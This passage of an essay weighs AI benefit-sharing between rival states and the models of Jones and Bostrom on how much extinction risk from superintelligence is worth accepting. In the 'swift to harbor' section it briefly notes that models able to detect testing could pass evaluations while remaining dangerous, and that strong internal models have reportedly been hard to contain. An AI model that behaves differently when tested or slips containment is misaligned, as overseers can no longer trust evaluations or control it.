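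Researchers disagree about whether trade makes conflict less likely. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in 1997 that pairs of countries that traded more had fewer military disputes between 1950 and 1985. But Katherine Barbieri found in 1996 that close trading partners had more disputes between 1870 and 1938. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade discourages war only while governments expect the trade to continue, which could explain both results.

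In 1941, for example, Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer. Japan's leaders expected the country to grow weaker as its reserves ran down, and they attacked in December while they still thought they had a chance. American limits on chip exports could have a similar effect if China's leaders came to believe that they were falling permanently behind. The comparison is loose, since China makes some of its own chips and has nuclear weapons, which make an attack by either side far more dangerous.

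### Proposals for sharing the gains

For these reasons, anyone who offers to share AI's benefits has to convince the other side that the sharing will continue. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back on it would be impossible or leave one much worse off. The commitment is credible if others believe it. AI agents might help by carrying out complicated agreements automatically, but they could make both promises and threats more believable.

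In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe how leading countries could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or profits. They think sharing could calm a race by making it less harmful to lose. But sharing resources could spread dangerous abilities, and companies may resist giving up profits. Sharing nuclear technology led to a similar problem when India made the plutonium for its 1974 bomb test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

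How easily the giver can take a benefit back also matters. Justen, in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, notes that a government can't easily take back money it has already paid, but can switch off access to an AI model at any time. Giving access is therefore safer for the government, but less reassuring to the recipient. He cites the Marshall Plan, America's aid to Europe after the Second World War, as an example of sharing that helped both sides. The United States also invited the Soviet Union, but Stalin refused and made Eastern Europe refuse too, partly because he feared American influence. Adversaries could also refuse if Amodei's coalition of democracies offered them AI's benefits.

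#### Claims on future profits

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate a large part of any profits so extreme that only a fundamental breakthrough could produce them. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), joining costs companies little while such profits seem unlikely, and it leaves them less profit to race for. Joining probably costs more now, since AI companies are much closer to such profits than they were in 2019. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes a more ambitious "Windfall Trust", which would hold a percentage of AI's returns for everyone alive.

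A percentage of profits is better than a fixed sum because it grows as profits grow. A payment of $1 trillion is about 3% of American yearly output today, but it would be only 0.003% of an economy a thousand times larger. However, a credible claim on profits needs a court or other authority that the companies and their governments can't overrule, because a state with overwhelming military power could stop paying.

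#### Deposits and defensive weapons

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. Most ordinary signals are weak evidence of restraint, because an aggressive government would also make speeches and sacrifices if they kept its rivals from acting until it was too strong to stop. Even a sincere government might change its mind, or lose an election, once it had the power.

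One of Patell and Guest's more promising ideas is a deposit, or escrow, that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. In the worked example, the stronger side gains 45 by breaking its promise, so the deposit would have to be worth more than 45 to it after the balance of power has shifted. The host would also have to act before the United States could take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest admit that no American government is likely to accept this today.

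In 1987 Drexler proposed weapons designed so that they can only defend. His 2018 talk presents them as a way out of the security dilemma, in which each side's preparations for defence look to the other like preparations for attack. Defensive weapons would address the fear of attack directly, which wealth alone doesn't. But the weapons would have to distinguish attack from defence reliably, and rivals would need proof that nobody could remove the restriction.

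#### Verified agreements

Governments could also try to prevent the shift in power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI advancing towards superintelligence. Each would check independently that the other was complying. Poorer states might join in return for a share of AI's benefits, an incentive that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses.

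Such a treaty would work only if the two countries could detect secret projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests tracking the location of all AI chips and banning data centres in bunkers or submarines. These measures would be easier to start before a country had built a large hidden stock of chips, and they would become less useful if better algorithms kept reducing the number of chips a dangerous system needs.

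None of these guarantees has to be perfect, because governments are uncertain about how far power will shift. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may not be sure that AI can provide a decisive advantage, or that the United States would abuse one. If the weaker side in the example is certain that its chances will fall to 10%, it will wait only if it thinks its rival is at least 89% likely to honour the promised 45 (40/45). Now suppose that it sees only an even chance of the shift, and expects a fair split of 50 if the shift doesn't happen. Waiting is then worthwhile if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to keep its word:

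0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.67 × 45 ≈ 40

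## Weighing the benefits against the risk of extinction

Even a perfect agreement between rival governments would not stop an AI from killing everyone if its developers had failed to align it. Some risk of extinction will probably remain whenever anyone builds superintelligence, so people have to decide how much risk the benefits are worth. Attempts to calculate the highest acceptable risk have produced answers from about 2% to 97%. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how much longer people would live and how much they would gain from being richer.

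### An AI that brings growth and danger

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which first circulated as a 2023 working paper, Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. (He wrote it before he went to work for Anthropic.) People choose how many years, T, to run it. For simplicity, all the danger and growth arrive at once, and survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever:

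consumption = today's consumption × e^(0.10 × T)

chance of survival = e^(−0.01 × T)

If people run the AI for 40 years, survivors consume about 55 times as much as today, but there is a 33% chance that nobody survives.

To judge whether that is a good bet, Jones compares the value of consumption with the value of being alive. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which is about $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a middle-aged person might have left. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of losing everything, so it is worth having as long as

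value of a year of life / a year's consumption < 10% / 1% = 10

The ratio is 6 today, so people should switch the AI on. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises. They should switch the AI off when the ratio reaches 10.

### Risk aversion

How soon that happens depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At 0, every extra dollar is worth the same. At 1, utility is logarithmic, as in Drexler's argument, so every doubling of consumption is worth the same. At 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and at 3 it is worth a quarter as much. People with a high coefficient won't risk much to get richer, because they gain little from it.

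With logarithmic utility, the ratio reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, so the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, despite the one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. With a coefficient of 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years, at a risk of about 2%.

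The answers are so different because, for any coefficient above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. In Jones's model with a coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is for the average American today. With a coefficient of 3, it would be a twelfth better, and few people would accept a large chance of death for gains that small.

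The result for logarithmic utility is also fragile. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio at which people should stop falls from 10 to 5. The current ratio is already 6, so they should never switch the AI on.

Jones's second model is more realistic in some ways. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, and adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

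| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones's slides for a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), give the limit for coefficients of 2 and 3 as "2% or less", but the table supports that only for 3. The difference matters because the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, almost exactly the limit for a coefficient of 2. For a coefficient of 1.5, the same formula gives a limit of about 10%.

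The choice also depends on income. In the first model with a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should want the AI to run for about 11 years, at an 11% risk of extinction, while someone who consumes twice the average should never want it switched on. The people building AI are mostly rich, but they may be less cautious than the average person. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones worries that entrepreneurs who tolerate a lot of risk "may be more willing to take these gambles". He adds that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

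The first model also exaggerates the benefit of AI, because it assumes that consumption would never grow without it. Houlden's (2024) extension of the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. With nearly logarithmic utility, this cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and the total risk from about 31% to 14%. The change is much smaller with higher risk aversion, because people were already unwilling to run the AI for long.

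### Why longer lives justify more risk

Halving mortality changes the result far more than infinite consumption does. With a coefficient of 3, infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of only 2.6%, while 10% growth combined with half the mortality justifies 26.5%. In the model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and years of life are also what people would lose to extinction.

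The figure of about 25% comes mostly from one simple calculation. Jones assumes a mortality rate of 1% a year, which means an average life of 100 years, and supposes that AI cuts it to 0.5%, for an average of 200. He also discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births. The value of the future therefore shrinks by 2% a year without AI and 1.5% with it. The smaller the rate, the more the whole future is worth, so the longer lives alone justify a risk of

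1 − 1.5% / 2% = 25%

Faster growth adds the remaining few percentage points. Without discounting, the limit would be 50%, since people would be risking 100 years of life to gain another 100.

Jones finds that the effect of discounting the future less depends on whether AI also lowers mortality. If AI only makes people richer, discounting less calls for more caution, because extinction would destroy more of value. With a coefficient of 2 and infinite consumption, the limit on acceptable extinction risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, the limit rises from 30% to 91%. Part of the reason is that the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever. In another of his examples, where the number of births each year is fixed, doubling the length of life only doubles the population, and the limit is 50%.

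### Paying to reduce the risk

In a later paper, Jones estimates how much people should pay to reduce the risk, deliberately giving no weight to future generations in the main calculation. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, provided the spending works (Jones). For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

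How much to spend depends on whether the money would help. If s is the share of output that goes on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending on reducing it rises by 1%, and the value of life is about 180 times a year's consumption. Even if effectiveness is only 0.1 and the risk is only 0.1%, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.1% × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of output on reducing the risk.

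Because nobody knows the true values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with the risk drawn at random between 0 and 2%, and with equally wide ranges for how much of it money could remove. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8%, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was mostly zero, because the risk was tiny or money could do little about it. One percent of American GDP is more than $300 billion a year, which is probably far more than the world spends on AI safety. The weakest part of the argument is how much risk the spending would remove, because Jones has no real data on this. Some of the money could also go to waste if there are too few good research projects to fund.

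### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom became known for warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction, so his 2026 paper surprised many of his readers. He argues that building superintelligence is more like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" than like Russian roulette. The condition is ageing and disease, which kill about 170,000 people a day. He takes a person-affecting view, on which the only interests that matter are those of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose.

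His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation medicine raises this to 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit is 33%. The general formula also allows for better or worse lives:

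x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and q₀ are the yearly mortality hazard and quality of life before a successful launch, and m₁ and q₁ are their values afterward. If people lived for 60 years and each year were twice as good as now, the limit would rise from 33% to 67%.

If mortality halves, as Jones assumes, this formula gives 50%, the same as his own model without discounting. Jones and Bostrom therefore disagree less about method than the 25% and the 97% suggest. Bostrom assumes a far larger gain in years and, in this first model, gives a year in the distant future the same weight as next year.

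The average also doesn't show who would benefit. If the treatment reached only a tenth of people, average life expectancy after success would be 176 years and the limit would still be 77%, but the other nine-tenths would be risking their remaining 40 years without gaining any extra years.

### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5% of people (1/40) die each year of other causes. Waiting is worthwhile while it adds more to the chance of a safe launch than it takes away through those deaths. On his equations, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

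(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. That gives 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, reaching 19% takes 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people alive today would die in the meantime, but the share who survive to enjoy very long lives would rise from 50% to 64%.

The table shows the best waiting times for several starting risks, as Bostrom reports them.

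| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is often pointless when progress in reducing the risk is very slow. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, a year's delay removes half a percentage point of risk, but 2.5% of people die during that year. A long wait is also unnecessary when progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls.

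Caring less about the distant future makes people more cautious. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, 1,400 years count as only about 33, and the 40 years people already expect count as about 18. These values reduce the limit in the first model from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, the wait for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years, because delay then postpones a better life as well as a longer one.

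Bostrom also allows for people valuing the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth. He uses a risk aversion coefficient of 0.26 for years of life, based on health research, which lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years. This coefficient still implies a fairly high tolerance for risk. Leaving discounting aside, a person with that coefficient and 40 years left would refuse a coin toss between 80 years and immediate death but accept one between about 105 years and immediate death. The figure comes from questions about ordinary lifespans, so nobody knows whether it applies to a choice involving centuries.

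The assumed death rate of 2.5% a year matters more. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The rate among people now alive would rise as they grew older, so they could still have an average of 40 years left, but most of the deaths would come later than in the model. A rough recalculation that starts at 0.75% and keeps the 40-year average gives a wait of about 15 years instead of 9.4, and a risk at launch of about 10% instead of 19%.

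The best launch date also depends on a person's age. Assuming American death rates and the same 50% risk falling by 10% a year, an 80-year-old would do best to wait about three years and a 20-year-old nearly 30. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour an earlier date.

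### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can study that system and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

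Developers could use the pause to test the system, launching soon if it kept passing and waiting if it kept failing. This is better than fixing a launch date in advance, but only if the tests are informative. Models that can detect when they are being tested could pass while remaining dangerous. Studying such a system might also be risky, since companies have reportedly struggled to contain their strongest internal models.

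A pause at the end also requires someone able to carry it out. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome kind is a leading developer using up its lead over competitors, but he notes that such leads are now only a few months long. A longer pause would need governments, and he lists many ways it could go wrong. For example, work might move to secret or military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Moving fast before the pause could also narrow the gap between competitors, leaving less time to go slowly at the end. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

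### Future generations

Extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might otherwise have been born, and a strict person-affecting view gives those lives no weight. A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* makes the related complaint that Jones's paper "massively overvalues options that risk extinction". Jones does count future births, but he admits that in his model a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, which would justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

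Häggström, the Swedish mathematician who criticised Amodei's essay, points out that Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. He objects that Bostrom can now promote a reckless conclusion while denying that he recommends it. In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom has said that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more complicated one and is worth studying separately. Studying a view separately is normal practice in philosophy, but it means that nobody should use the 97% to guide policy without first deciding how much future people matter.

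Even a little concern for future generations changes the result a lot. In the example with a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait for people now alive is 9.4 years, which gives them an average of about 910 years of life. If they accepted a tenth less, they could wait nearly 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait even longer. For that person, the drawback of delay is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, an invented figure, the best wait is about 38 years and the risk at launch is below 1%.

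### Consent

Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", although launching advanced AI would risk the life of every person on Earth. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a complete ban, so he asks instead for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept risks close to those in Bostrom's tables, even for a thousand years of life. This is only his guess, but Bostrom's models can't rule it out, because they calculate what would lengthen people's lives rather than what people want.

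A defender of an early launch could reply that waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to it. An 80-year-old who would gladly take the risk may die because a majority of younger people voted to delay. But most people think it is worse to endanger someone's life without permission than to fail to provide a possible cure. The surgery comparison supports Häggström, since a doctor is not allowed to operate on an unwilling patient even when the operation would probably help.

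Majority support would not fully solve the problem either. Billions of people could vote no and still face the same risk as everyone else, and children and future generations could not vote. A vote would at least make it harder for a few companies to decide alone.

### Killing 97% so that 3% live long

Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die at launch. One reader applied this to a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the launch is better by the first formula, even though nearly everyone would call it mass murder.

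The reader then argued that Bostrom's original gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the 3% who survived the massacre could rebuild and have descendants, while a failed launch would leave nobody to do so.

Bostrom answered that the first model shows under what conditions life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models include more of what matters. He also suggested that actively killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results were the same. Finally, choosing the victims by lottery would give everyone an equal chance but leave the outcomes extremely unequal, and some people object to that inequality in itself.

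These replies help, but they don't make the arithmetic a good guide to action. Launching a superintelligence is something people do, not merely allow. The later models can also favour launching at high risk. If a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the basic timing model favours launching when the risk is still 32%, which in the model is equivalent to killing nearly a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest. The comparison shows that an average can rise while most people lose, so a limit based only on averages will be too high for most people's ethics. It doesn't show that every risk is wrong, since people accept small risks of death for much smaller benefits.

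### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for an early launch also weakens if people could live much longer without one. Suppose ordinary research, perhaps with the help of less powerful AI, gave the average person 200 more years instead of 40. In the first model, the limit would fall only from 97% to 86%, because 1,400 years is still far more than 200. But in the timing model, if the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would grow from 9.4 to about 24 years, because people would be less likely to die while waiting. The risk at launch would then drop from 19% to 4%.

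Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough of this kind could postpone the best launch date considerably. He notes that people wouldn't need to have the treatment yet, as long as they were confident it was coming. For example, if they expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years. Critics complain that he works out the consequences of such a breakthrough without estimating its likelihood, which his results depend on. He has replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason to pause late rather than early.

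The evidence on ageing supports his doubts about a breakthrough within a few years, since no treatment has yet been shown to slow ageing in people. But it also makes living 1,400 years uncertain, even with superintelligence. Funding research into ageing would help people directly and also reduce the harm of waiting for safer AI.

### A third outcome: permanent tyranny

Bostrom's first formula has only two outcomes, very long lives or death. Superintelligence might also obey a small group who used it to rule everyone else permanently. To include this, let x be the chance of extinction, y the chance of tyranny, and q the value of a year under tyranny compared with a year of life today. A q of 1 means life is as good as now, 0 means it is no better than being dead, and a negative number means it is worse. If the rulers let people have the same medicine, launching raises the expected value of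 people's lives when

(1 − x − y) × 1,400 + y × q × 1,400 > 40

The table uses invented probabilities, with a 20% chance of extinction in every row. The results are in years of life as good as today's, and the threshold to exceed is 40.

| Chance of tyranny | Value of a year under tyranny | Result if people live 1,400 years | Result if people live 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1,120 | 48 |
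| 10% | 0.5 | 1,050 | 45 |
| 10% | −1 | 840 | 36 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 840 | 36 |
| 40% | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If people would live for 1,400 years, a small chance of tyranny reverses the result only if life under it is dreadful. If they would gain only 20 years, a 10% chance of a tyranny worse than death is enough to reverse it. When tyranny is as likely as success and as bad as life today is good, the two cancel out, however long people live.

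Rearranging the formula gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking:

x < 97% − y × (1 − q)

With a 10% chance of tyranny, the limit is 92% if q is 0.5, 77% if q is −1, and 37% if q is −5. Discounting the future by 3% a year lowers the 97% to 44%, so the limit for a q of −1 falls from 77% to 24%. These limits are still high, though below 97%, and they don't count future generations, who would also have to live under the tyranny.

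The value of q is a matter of judgement. Most people living under dictatorships today clearly prefer their lives to death, which suggests that q is positive. But past dictators grew old and died, and they needed soldiers and workers who could turn against them. A ruler with rejuvenation medicine and an obedient AI might never lose power, and could even prevent people from escaping by dying. The medicine that makes success so valuable would then make this outcome worse, because people would have to endure it for centuries. If the rulers kept the medicine for themselves, their subjects would suffer for about 40 years instead of 1,400.

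Some danger of tyranny exists even without superintelligence, so a full comparison would count only the danger that superintelligence adds. It would also include the effect of a delay on that danger. Safety research may steadily reduce the risk of extinction during a delay, but the chance of tyranny could rise if the delay left the strongest AI in the hands of a few companies or an army. Waiting would do more good if governments used the time to make sure that no small group could control the system alone.
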